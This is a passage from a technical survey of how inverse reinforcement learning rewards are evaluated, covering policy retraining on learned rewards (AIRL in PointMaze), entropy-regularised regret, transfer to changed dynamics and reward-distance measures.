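where $f$ is a neural network that serves as the learned reward. Each round has three steps. The current policy $\pi$ generates trajectories, the discriminator trains to separate them from the demonstrations, and the policy trains to look more like the expert. The policy's reward in the last step is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$.

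The resulting policy has trained on a different reward in each of many rounds, and the finished reward is only the last of these. A good return shows that the whole process can imitate the expert, but not that a new policy could learn the task from the finished reward. Testing that requires training a new policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark of imitation returns is in a sense "testing on the training set", and they train new policies when they test transfer.

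The distinction mattered in *Guided Cost Learning*, whose method also alternates between the two kinds of learning but learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Finn and colleagues gave a PR2 robot 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each of two tasks. When the task was placing a dish in a rack, the policy trained alongside the cost and the policy optimised on the finished cost both succeeded every time. When it was pouring almonds, the policy trained alongside the cost succeeded 84.7% of the time, and the policy optimised on the finished cost succeeded 34% of the time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

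That advice is sensible for building a robot that pours, but 34% is the relevant number for judging whether IRL recovered the goal. The reoptimised policies had to handle new positions of the target cup without the further cost learning that the other policies received at those positions. The drop therefore reflects both the retraining and the changed task.

### PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass must get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave AIRL 100,000 time steps of its behaviour. They used two versions of AIRL, one that learned a reward depending only on the state and one that learned a reward depending on the action as well. They also learned one reward by regression on true reward values and another from comparisons between short pieces of trajectory, which they labelled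 using the true reward.

They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train nine new policies on each finished reward for a million steps each. All returns below are measured with the true reward in the training environment, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside | Policies trained afresh, mean | 95% interval |
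|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (control) | – | −5.19 | −6.04 to −4.46 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.26 to −4.70 |
| Preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.90 to −5.26 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −27.3 to −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −31.7 to −29.9 |

AIRL's own policies matched the control run, but new policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards had returns 22 and 26 lower than the control's. These gaps are large for an environment where the control return is about −5.

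Training error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The same algorithm with the same settings did well on the true reward and on two other learned rewards. The AIRL rewards were also much further from the true reward than those two when the rewards were compared directly. The nine runs on the state-only reward ended with almost identical returns, whereas random training failures would probably have produced more varied ones. All nine could still have got stuck in the same way during training, and the true returns alone cannot rule that out.

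AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, so Gleave and colleagues trained it with five seeds and kept the run with the highest true return. This selection makes AIRL's failure more striking, but it also means that −5.43 and −5.05 are probably better than a typical AIRL policy would achieve. The nine seeds varied only the policy training, so each AIRL row describes a single learned reward, and the narrow intervals don't show how often AIRL produces a reward that cannot be reused.

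The same table includes "Mirage", a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed by hand to fool their distance measures. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it returned −30.4. This result is a good argument for training a policy, because the algorithm searches for high reward and so tends to find the errors that matter most for behaviour. A check limited to places the expert visits would have missed the error in Mirage.

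### Why the fresh policies failed

In theory, they should have succeeded. Fu and colleagues show that if AIRL's training reaches its ideal end point, the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Then $f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s)$, which for a soft-optimal expert is a reward with an expected value difference of zero.

But the discriminator learns only from the states in its training data. Late in training, the policy behaves much like the expert, so nearly all the data come from states near the route to the goal. Little in the training then keeps $f$ accurate elsewhere, and what the discriminator learned in early rounds can drift as the network adapts to newer data. This doesn't harm the policy trained alongside it, which already stays near the route. A new policy, however, starts by moving at random, and most of the states it first reaches are away from that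 route. If $f$ happens to be high at some of them, the policy may settle there and never reach the goal.

Gleave and colleagues offer the core of the explanation, that the rewards are reasonable on transitions from AIRL's own policy but not on those from a policy starting from scratch. This explanation fits the success of the other two learned rewards, whose training data came from a distribution the experimenters chose rather than from a policy converging on the expert. But those methods also had direct access to information about the true reward, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

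A difference in entropy bonus may be a second cause. AIRL's own policy maximises $f - \log\pi$, which includes a full entropy bonus, and Gleave and colleagues list an entropy weight of 1.0 for it. Their fresh policies used 0.01. This would hardly matter in PointMaze if $f$ were perfect, but when $f$ is flawed, a policy with less incentive to vary its actions may settle more firmly on behaviour that $f$ overrates.

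Later work on adversarial methods treats this as a known problem. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one, and adds a supervised loss on expert data to the discriminator's objective. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a discriminator updated only once per policy step lags behind the policy and produces a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. One remedy in the paper is to keep training the discriminator on stored examples from earlier rounds, which should also slow the drift in states the policy no longer visits.

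Rewards learned from preferences, without adversarial training, can fail in the same way. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports cases, called relearning failures, where a finished reward could not train a new policy. Their severity depended on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in its training data. This is compatible with the good result for preference comparisons in PointMaze, where the data did not depend on a learning policy. McKinney and colleagues also observe that earlier work had mainly reported policies trained alongside the reward, and they call for more evaluation by retraining.

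### Entropy-regularised regret

Recent theory often uses a version of regret that counts the entropy bonus as part of the value. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for tasks that last a fixed number of steps $T$, without discounting. In the notation used here, the regularised value of a policy is

$$V_{\text{soft}}^{\pi}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

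Let $\pi_R$ be the soft-optimal policy for the true reward and $\pi_{\hat R}$ the one for the learned reward. The regret is then

$$V_{\text{soft}}^{\pi_R}(R) - V_{\text{soft}}^{\pi_{\hat R}}(R).$$

For a soft-optimal policy, $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi_R(a|s)$ has the same value for every action in a state. Using this fact at each step turns the regret into a sum of differences between action probabilities:

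$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat R}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\hat R}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_R(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. So this regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies agree in every state the learned one visits. Ordinary regret is zero for any policy that earns as much as the best one, even if it acts differently.

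The two measures can rank rewards in opposite orders. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with $\alpha=1$:

| Learned reward | Chance of the better action | Average true reward | Entropy-regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 73% | 0.73 | 0 |
| True reward times ten | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Zero for both actions | 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 |

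The true reward times ten gives the highest average true reward, and the zero reward gives the lowest. Entropy-regularised regret ranks the zero reward above the true reward times ten, because choosing at random is closer to the expert's 73% than near-certainty is. The regularised measure is therefore useful for predicting a soft-optimal expert, including its mistakes, but poorly suited to training a robot to collect as much reward as possible.

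Regularised regret doesn't depend on how software breaks ties, because the soft-optimal policy is unique apart from arbitrary choices in states the agent can't reach. It also changes smoothly with the reward, whereas ordinary regret jumps in the three-cell corridor. Villin and colleagues show that regularised regret is a kind of squared distance in the reward parameters (formally, a Bregman divergence of the optimal value), weighted by how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. For small errors, halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter. This lets them turn a bound on the error in the reward into a bound on regret.

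The drawback is a dependence on $\alpha$, which Villin and colleagues assume the learner knows. If the assumed value is wrong, their guarantees include an extra error term.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers train new policies, but under very different conditions. Villin and colleagues optimise a new policy for each environment they test. Their environments are small enough to solve exactly (their random MDPs have 20 states and 5 actions), so all of the regret comes from the reward and none from training error.

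*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger tasks. Its method, LFIRL, never trains a policy against a changing reward, so there is no adversarially trained policy to report. Chen, Zhang and colleagues train a new policy on the finished reward with soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, and measure how often it reaches the goal in three mazes. With default settings, it succeeded 98% of the time in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest.

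Those last two numbers are hard to interpret because their table has no entry for a policy trained on the true reward. A success rate of 31% could reflect a poor reward or a hard maze. A separate measurement in the paper suggests that the maze was the cause, since the learned reward correlated with the true one about as well in the largest maze (0.84) as in the smallest (0.83).

Chen and colleagues plot LFIRL as a fixed final score and the competing methods as curves over their training steps. It is unclear whether those curves follow policies trained alongside the reward. If they do, LFIRL's test was harder, and the comparison understates how good its rewards are relative to the others.

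*IR$^3$* (2026) applies retraining to language models. It reconstructs the reward behind a fine-tuned model, then checks that reward by using it to retrain the model from its state before fine-tuning, a step it calls "forward verification". The new models scored 0.06 to 0.26 below the original fine-tuned models in true reward, and recovered 96–99% of the gain from fine-tuning. That percentage is the share of the expert's return described earlier, with the starting model in place of a random policy. The paper uses this test because a reconstructed reward can correlate well with the true one on average and still be wrong in the regions that most influence training. The test is probably less demanding than PointMaze, since the new policy starts from a capable model and never goes through a long phase of random behaviour.

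The score also depends on how long the new policy is trained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this by training policies with new seeds on rewards that its method had corrected using human feedback. The policies still came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, even when trained for longer than during the repair. The paper nevertheless recommends retraining for the same number of steps as the repair used, because a reward that works under a given amount of optimisation may fail under more. The return at the end of retraining is therefore evidence about the reward at that training length, and doesn't show whether the policy would have got worse with further training.

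## Moving the learned reward to an environment with different dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning has an obvious competitor, which is to copy the expert's actions and forget about rewards. In the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations, a good copy earns as much as the expert does. The usual argument for learning a reward is that it should stay useful after the environment changes, when the copied actions may no longer work. A transfer test checks this directly:

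1. Run IRL on demonstrations from a training environment.
2. Freeze the learned reward.
3. Train a new policy on it in a test environment, or plan exactly if the environment is small enough.
4. Measure the policy's true return in the test environment.
5. Compare this with the return of a policy trained there on the true reward, and with that of a policy copied from the expert and moved across unchanged.

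The return of the policy trained on the true reward estimates the best achievable return. A comparison with the copied policy shows whether learning a reward was worthwhile.

### What changes between training and test

Papers use "transfer" for several different changes. The smallest is a new starting state. A reward that makes the expert's policy optimal from every state will pass this test, so a failure suggests a problem in states the demonstrations did not cover. With the corridor reward that gives 0.95 for ending in A, the robot loses nothing when it starts in B but loses 9 when it starts in A.

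A new layout does not always change the dynamics. In the 2011 objectworld tests, only the objects moved and the dynamics stayed the same, so the transfer scores showed whether a reward depended on the right features. Moving a wall in a maze does change the dynamics, because the same push from the same position now ends somewhere else.

Other tests keep the map and change how the agent's actions work. Gleave and colleagues give an example on a 3 by 3 grid, with two rewards called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. If moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff goes through the top row instead of the middle row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a penalty of 4. An experimenter who trained policies only without slipping could wrongly conclude that the two rewards are equivalent.

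Altering the agent's body also changes the dynamics, and can make the task harder to learn. *oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then doubled the length of its legs or shortened one of them. With long legs, AIRL's policy scored −11.6, against 142.9 for a policy trained on the true reward. With one short leg, it scored 134.3 against 335.4. But *oIRL* transferred the trained policy without retraining it on the learned reward in the new body, so these scores measure how robust the policy is and are poor evidence about the reward.

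### The 2017 experiments

Gleave and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with adding a changed environment to the retraining test. Fu and colleagues compared the state-only and state-action versions of AIRL.

Fu and colleagues' smallest test used randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in state 0, and the agent always started in state 1. The state-only version of their method recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a heavily shaped reward. They then replaced the transition probabilities with new random ones and planned with each learned reward. The state-only reward still produced optimal behaviour, but the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

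In a larger test, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during training and the right side at test time. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

In the last test, an ant that had learned to run forwards had its two front legs disabled and shrunk. It then needed a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs.

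| What moved to the disabled ant | Mean true return, 5 runs |
|---|---|
| True reward (control) | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Copied policy (GAIL) | −58.8 |

GAIL is an imitation method that returns a policy but no reusable reward. Its policy was close to optimal with all four legs working but failed to move forward with only two. The state-only reward transferred better, closing about half of the gap between GAIL's policy and the control.

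The other half could be reward error or training error. Training a new policy from scratch on the same reward with an undamaged ant would have helped to separate the two, but for that ant Fu and colleagues report only the policy trained alongside the reward. The GAN-GCL results are not very useful for judging transfer either, because this method, which classifies whole trajectories instead of single actions, had already done badly on the undamaged ant.

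### Rewards that work under any dynamics

Fu and colleagues explain these results with the concept of a *disentangled* reward. A learned reward $R'$ is disentangled with respect to the true reward $R$ and a set of dynamics if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The definition uses soft-optimal policies, so the two policies must also give inferior actions the same probabilities.

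"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives conditions under which a test in one environment is enough. Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward produces the right policy in the training environment, and the training dynamics satisfy a "decomposability" condition. Then the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, meaning that it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics.

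The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have soft Q-values that differ only by some function $f(s)$ of the state. Substituting this into the recursive equation for the Q-values gives, for every action $a$,

$$R'(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(\cdot|s,a)}[f(s')] - f(s).$$

No other term in the equation depends on the action, so the expected value of $f$ at the next state must be the same for every action. If the dynamics are deterministic, all the states the agent can reach from $s$ in one step have the same value of $f$.

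Decomposability requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under this condition, these local equalities make $f$ constant across all states, and $R'$ differs from $R$ only by a constant.

A ring of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, shows what goes wrong without this condition. The robot must step left or right every time, so it always moves between even and odd cells, and no link connects the two groups. With $\gamma=0.9$, an IRL algorithm could add 10 to the reward in even cells and −9 in odd cells. This is potential shaping, so it doesn't change the robot's behaviour on the ring. But if the test environment allows the robot to stand still, it can wait in an even cell and collect the extra 10 at every step. Fu and colleagues note that one way to satisfy the condition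 is to let the robot stay put in every state.

The theorem also covers random dynamics, but the last step of its proof does not follow in that case, because equal averages do not imply equal values. In a world with two states where every action leads to each state with probability one half, the states are linked, so the theorem's condition holds. But actions have no effect there, so a soft-optimal expert acts at random under any state-only reward. Its behaviour therefore fits every such reward, including the true reward with its sign reversed. An agent that optimises the reversed reward in a world where actions matter will avoid the states the expert was seeking.

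This probably had no effect on the 16-state experiment. Requiring equal averages across the 4 actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for the 16 unknown values of $f$. Because the transition probabilities were drawn at random, almost certainly only a constant $f$ satisfies them all.

AIRL applies the idea by splitting the function inside its discriminator into two parts:

$$f_{\text{AIRL}}(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

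Here $g$ is the reward that AIRL returns, and $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic, decomposable environment with a state-only true reward, perfect training makes $g$ the true reward plus a constant and $h$ the expert's value function plus a constant. However, a state-only $g$ cannot represent a true reward that penalizes effort.

### Why shaping sometimes survives a change of dynamics

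Fu and colleagues also prove a converse theorem, that a reward which is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their proof uses an agent that starts in S and chooses between action $a$, which leads to A, and action $b$, which leads to B. The agent receives +1 for returning from A to S and −1 for returning from B. An equivalent reward gives these amounts one step earlier, with +1 for taking $a$ in S and −1 for taking $b$. Under either reward, the agent goes back and forth between S and A. If the two actions are then swapped, so that $a$ leads to B, an agent trained on the rearranged reward still takes $a$ and receives −1 under the original reward on every round trip.

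The rearranged reward is the original plus potential shaping. This seems to contradict Gleave and colleagues, who show that rewards which differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale have the same optimal policies for *every* choice of dynamics and starting states. The proof that shaping preserves optimal policies uses a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel, and it does not depend on how the agent moves.

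The two results concern different ways of writing the reward down. If the learned reward is a function of the state, the action and the next state, the shaping term uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. The terms cancel in any environment. But many algorithms learn a reward $R'(s,a)$ that does not take the next state as an input. To include shaping, such a reward has to use the next state that the action led to during *training*. Write $T(s,a)$ for that state and $T'(s,a)$ for the state the action leads to in the test environment. For a state-only true reward and deterministic dynamics,

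$$R'(s,a) = \underbrace{R(s) + \gamma\Phi(T'(s,a)) - \Phi(s)}_{\text{harmless in the test environment}} + \underbrace{\gamma\left[\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(T'(s,a))\right]}_{\text{left over}}.$$

The leftover term is zero if the dynamics have not changed. Otherwise it changes the reward, and the agent may pursue that change.

The corridor makes the difference concrete. Shape its reward with potentials of 0, 10 and 20, as before, and store the result by state and action:

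| Cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B | −10 | −1 | 9 |
| C (charger) | −11 | −1 | −1 |

With the original controls, the robot walks to the charger and stays there. If someone reverses the controls, so that "right" moves the robot left, pressing "right" in A pushes the robot into the left-hand wall, but the table still gives a reward of 9 each time. The plan that maximizes the table's reward is to push against the wall forever, which earns a learned return of 90 and a true return of 0. Even a robot that starts at the charger leaves it to get to the wall. If the same shaped reward also took the next state as input, it would give 0 for hitting the wall and 9 for each step towards C, and the robot would go to the charger.

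The converse theorem is right for rewards that depend on the state and action, but Fu and colleagues state it too broadly, for rewards that may also depend on the next state. The narrower version can be shown using dynamics in which all actions in a state have the same effect. A soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward then picks among them uniformly, and a learned reward can match this only if it is the same for every action in that state.

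Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, give the same diagnosis and try to keep rewards that depend on actions. Their method encodes the state and the action separately and trains the encoders to retain as little information as possible about the next state. The discriminator receives only these encodings, so it has little information from which to learn a shaping term. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, the resulting rewards agreed better with the true reward and led to higher returns than those of other adversarial methods. Removing information about the next state probably makes it difficult for the method to recover true rewards that depend on that state.

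### PointMaze after the wall moves

Gleave and colleagues repeated the 2017 maze test with more controls. They moved the wall, so a policy from the original maze would run straight into it. They then trained nine new policies on the true reward and on each of the learned rewards they had tested in the original maze.

| Reward | Original maze | Moved wall |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (control) | −5.19 | −6.59 |
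| Regression | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's rewards were already unusable for training a new policy in the original environment (left-hand column), so the poor results after the wall was moved (right-hand column) do not show that the change in dynamics caused the failure. The gap to the control is smaller after the move, falling from 22 to 16 for the state-only reward. A transfer test is therefore hard to interpret unless a new policy is also trained on the learned reward in the original environment.

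These results weaken the practical claim made in 2017 that AIRL with a state-only reward learns a reward that can be optimised again in a different environment. An unlucky run is not the obvious explanation, because these rewards came from the best of five runs. The results do not refute the theorem about state-only rewards, because it assumes that the learned reward produces exactly the right policy in the training environment, and policies trained from scratch show that these rewards did not.

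The two papers may disagree because of training details. Fu and colleagues used a reward term that was linear in its inputs, which leaves less room for strange values where there is no data. They chose settings by grid search and trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds to limit its drift, which they describe as only a partial remedy. Luo and colleagues go further and define the reward as an ensemble of discriminators from throughout training, so that a randomly initialised policy also gets sensible feedback.

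The regression and preference rewards, which had the advantage of labels based on the true reward, did about as well as the true reward in both mazes. The preference reward beat the control after the wall moved, probably because of chance variation in policy training, which suggests that differences of one or two points aren't meaningful. In this task, having accurate rewards over a wide range of states seems to have mattered more than whether the reward could depend on the action.

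### Watching the expert under more than one dynamics

One way to remove harmful shaping is to make the reward depend only on the state. Another is to observe an expert with the same reward in a second environment.

Return to the corridor with reversed controls, and suppose that the charger now pays for each step that *begins* in C, so that the reward itself does not depend on the controls. One soft-optimal expert demonstrates with normal controls and another with reversed ones. Any state-action reward that fits the normal expert is the true reward plus shaping with some potential $f$, and any reward that fits the reversed expert is the true reward plus shaping with some potential $k$. A reward that fits both must satisfy, for every state and action,

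$$\gamma f(T(s,a)) - f(s) = \gamma k(T'(s,a)) - k(s).$$

For the action "stay", both sides involve only the current cell, so $f$ and $k$ must be equal. Pressing "right" in A leads to B with normal controls and to A with reversed ones, so A and B must have the same potential. Pressing "right" in B leads to C or to A, so C and A must also have the same potential. The potential is therefore the same everywhere, and the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant, which neither could do alone.

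Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the general test to Rolland and colleagues. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state in each environment. Each column shows how the reward changes when that state's potential changes. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2|\mathcal S|-1$, which is 5 in the corridor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cite their earlier result that knowing the reward up to a constant is necessary for exact transfer to every environment in a full-dimensional set of dynamics, such as all dynamics close to a given one.

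The rank test assumes that the observer knows both experts' policies perfectly. A finite number of demonstrations can at best yield a reward under which both experts are *nearly* optimal, and such a reward can fail in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, in which the expert wants to be in state 1. In one environment, the agent lands in state 0 with probability 75% whatever it does. In the other, it lands there with probability 25%, except that one action taken in state 0 raises this probability by $\beta$. The rank test succeeds for any $\beta$ above zero. But if $\beta$ is tiny, both experts act almost at random, and both are nearly optimal under the true reward with its sign reversed. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent that optimizes this reversed reward avoids state 1.

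### Worst-case regret

To handle approximate solutions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define transfer by the largest regret over a whole family $\mathcal P$ of dynamics. With $\pi_P(R)$ for the soft-optimal policy under dynamics $P$ and reward $R$, and values that include the entropy bonus, this is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\left[V_P^{\pi_P(R)}(R) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat R)}(R)\right].$$

A reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to $\mathcal P$ if this number is at most $\varepsilon$. Because the number is a maximum, a reward can fail on one bad environment, which makes the test much stricter than one based on an average. The score also depends on the choice of $\mathcal P$. For example, the reversed corridor is included if $\mathcal P$ contains all possible dynamics, but not if it contains only slightly different floors.

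They then replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. All the shapings that one environment allows form a flat subspace in the space of rewards, much like a plane in three dimensions. If the subspaces of two environments are nearly parallel, a small error in fitting each expert allows a large error in the reward. The relevant number is $\theta_2$, the second of the "principal angles" between them. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant shifts. If each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to *all* dynamics with

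$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. For small angles, halving the angle multiplies the bound by about four.

The constants make the guarantee very weak in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor $|\mathcal A|^{2+H}e^{2R_{\max}H/\alpha}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=1$, this factor alone is about $8\times10^{15}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case. The bound also gets worse as the expert becomes more deterministic, which makes sense because such an expert reveals less about the actions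 it avoids.

A reward learned from a single expert provably transfers to dynamics close to the training dynamics. The error grows with the largest principal angle between the two sets of dynamics.

Their experiments give better support for the role of the angle than for the size of the bound. They used a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further, with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and in a grid without wind where the meanings of the actions were shifted round. With stronger wind, the two training environments differed more, and the learned reward transferred better to both test environments. They varied the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million, far more than anyone would collect from people.

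### Choosing the environments

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, a researcher who can reconfigure the environment should choose carefully. Villin and colleagues study this problem, with a finite list of available dynamics and an expert who demonstrates in whichever one the learner picks. Their method has two phases:

1. In a warm-up phase, take the environments in turn until the reward estimate is reasonably reliable.
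2. After that, estimate for each environment how strongly the expert's policy there would react to small changes in the reward. Pick the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, collect a demonstration, and update the estimate.

After the warm-up, the worst-case regret over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. For other environments, the bound has an additional term that more demonstrations do not reduce. This term comes from aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments.

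In one experiment, Villin and colleagues used 100 random mazes with 49 cells each and three possible goals. Choosing mazes actively, without the warm-up, took 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case regret that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The version with the warm-up, which is the one the theorems cover, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. They conclude that their warm-up is too cautious.

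The active method often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of open space, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary cells. A successful demonstration would reveal less about this.

Villin and colleagues ran another experiment on their 20-state random MDPs. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 training dynamics, then measured its worst regret over 1,000 new dynamics. The training sets were either "uniform", with every pair of dynamics differing by a similar amount, or "arbitrary", with some dynamics close together and others isolated.

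| Method | Worst regret × 100, uniform set | Worst regret × 100, arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments accounts for almost all of the gain in the uniform sets. Choosing them cleverly adds little there but matters much more in the arbitrary sets.

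The bottom two rows count against the usual argument for IRL. With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions. These rewards could depend on the action, which also caused trouble in 2017. The comparison also covers only worst cases, so the reward might still do better on average. But it is good evidence that learning a reward does not by itself ensure transfer.

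The method assumes that $\alpha$ is known and that the reward is linear in known features. Villin and colleagues tested it only in small environments. It is not yet known whether the savings carry over to robots and neural networks.

### One source environment and limited data

Researchers often can't collect demonstrations in a second environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a source environment with expert data and a target environment with ordinary data. The two may also differ in discount factor and in the strength of the entropy bonus. To get a unique reward, they fix its average in each state under an "anchor" policy.

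Such a convention has no effect on behaviour within one environment, but it is an assumption that can change behaviour when the reward is moved to an environment with different dynamics. Suppose an observer of the corridor, where the robot is again rewarded for each step that ends at the charger in C, assigns "stay" a reward of 0 in every cell. The reward that fits the expert is then 10 for pressing "right" in B, −10 for pressing "left" in C, and 0 for everything else. With normal controls, the robot still goes to the charger and stays. With reversed controls, it moves back and forth between A and B forever, collecting 10 each time it presses "right" in B. Hao and colleagues state explicitly that they study estimation error after someone has chosen a convention, not whether the choice was correct.

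They compare two ways of using the data. The two-stage method estimates the source reward, freezes it, and then solves the target problem. The coupled method solves both sets of equations together, which cancels the leading effect of one kind of error in fitting the source data. The test was a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments, in which they perturbed how patients respond. The methods had 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. With the lowest target entropy bonus, the results were:

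| Method | Regret in target | Squared error in target values | Squared error in source reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Two-stage, then joint correction | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

Coupling cut the error in the predicted values by 92% but the regret by less than 2%. The two-stage method predicted patient outcomes badly, but its policy chose nearly the same treatments. An analyst who only wants a treatment policy could therefore use either method, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting outcomes. The method in the last row has more than three times the reward error of the two-stage method but slightly lower regret.

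A change of dynamics can also push an agent into states it never visited during the demonstrations. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fill these gaps in coverage with data from other agents. They assume that many agents with different rewards act in the same environment, and that their log-probabilities of actions are combinations of a few shared patterns. For example, if one user of a recommender system never sees a certain kind of item, other users' choices still help to estimate whether that user would like it. They also need an anchor convention and assume that every agent's true reward satisfies it.

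The transfer test used RecSim, a simulated recommender in which users tire of topics. Each user's favourite genre was gradually removed from the recommendations, and planning was exact and used the learned rewards. Copying actions worked well before the change but got worse as the new environment diverged from the original. For two methods that learn from each user separately, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent in states missing from that user's data. The pooled method showed no clear decline (an estimated gain of 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3).

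Tran and colleagues also had a navigation task and a driving task but did not use them to test transfer. In both tasks, ordinary trajectories already showed the features that mattered for the reward, so plausible changes in dynamics did not push the agents clearly outside their data. Planning was also approximate, so the scores would have included training error. A transfer test in either task might have given good scores to rewards that fail in RecSim.

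## Comparing the learned reward with the true one directly

A transfer test covers only the environments that somebody builds, and each one needs another round of planning or training. In a synthetic test, the experimenter has the true reward and can compare it with the learned one value by value, without computing any policies. Choosing which differences to ignore is the hard part. Rescaling and potential shaping never change which policies are optimal. A good measure should therefore give a perfect score to a learned reward that differs from the true one only in those ways, but most measures in use do not.

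### Squared and absolute distance

The simplest measure averages the gap between the two rewards:

$$D_p(R,\hat R)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\,\big|R(s,a,s')-\hat R(s,a,s')\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the mean absolute error, and with $p=2$ it is the root-mean-square error. The coverage distribution $\mathcal D$ sets how much weight each transition gets. It can be uniform in a small environment but usually comes from recorded behaviour in a large one.

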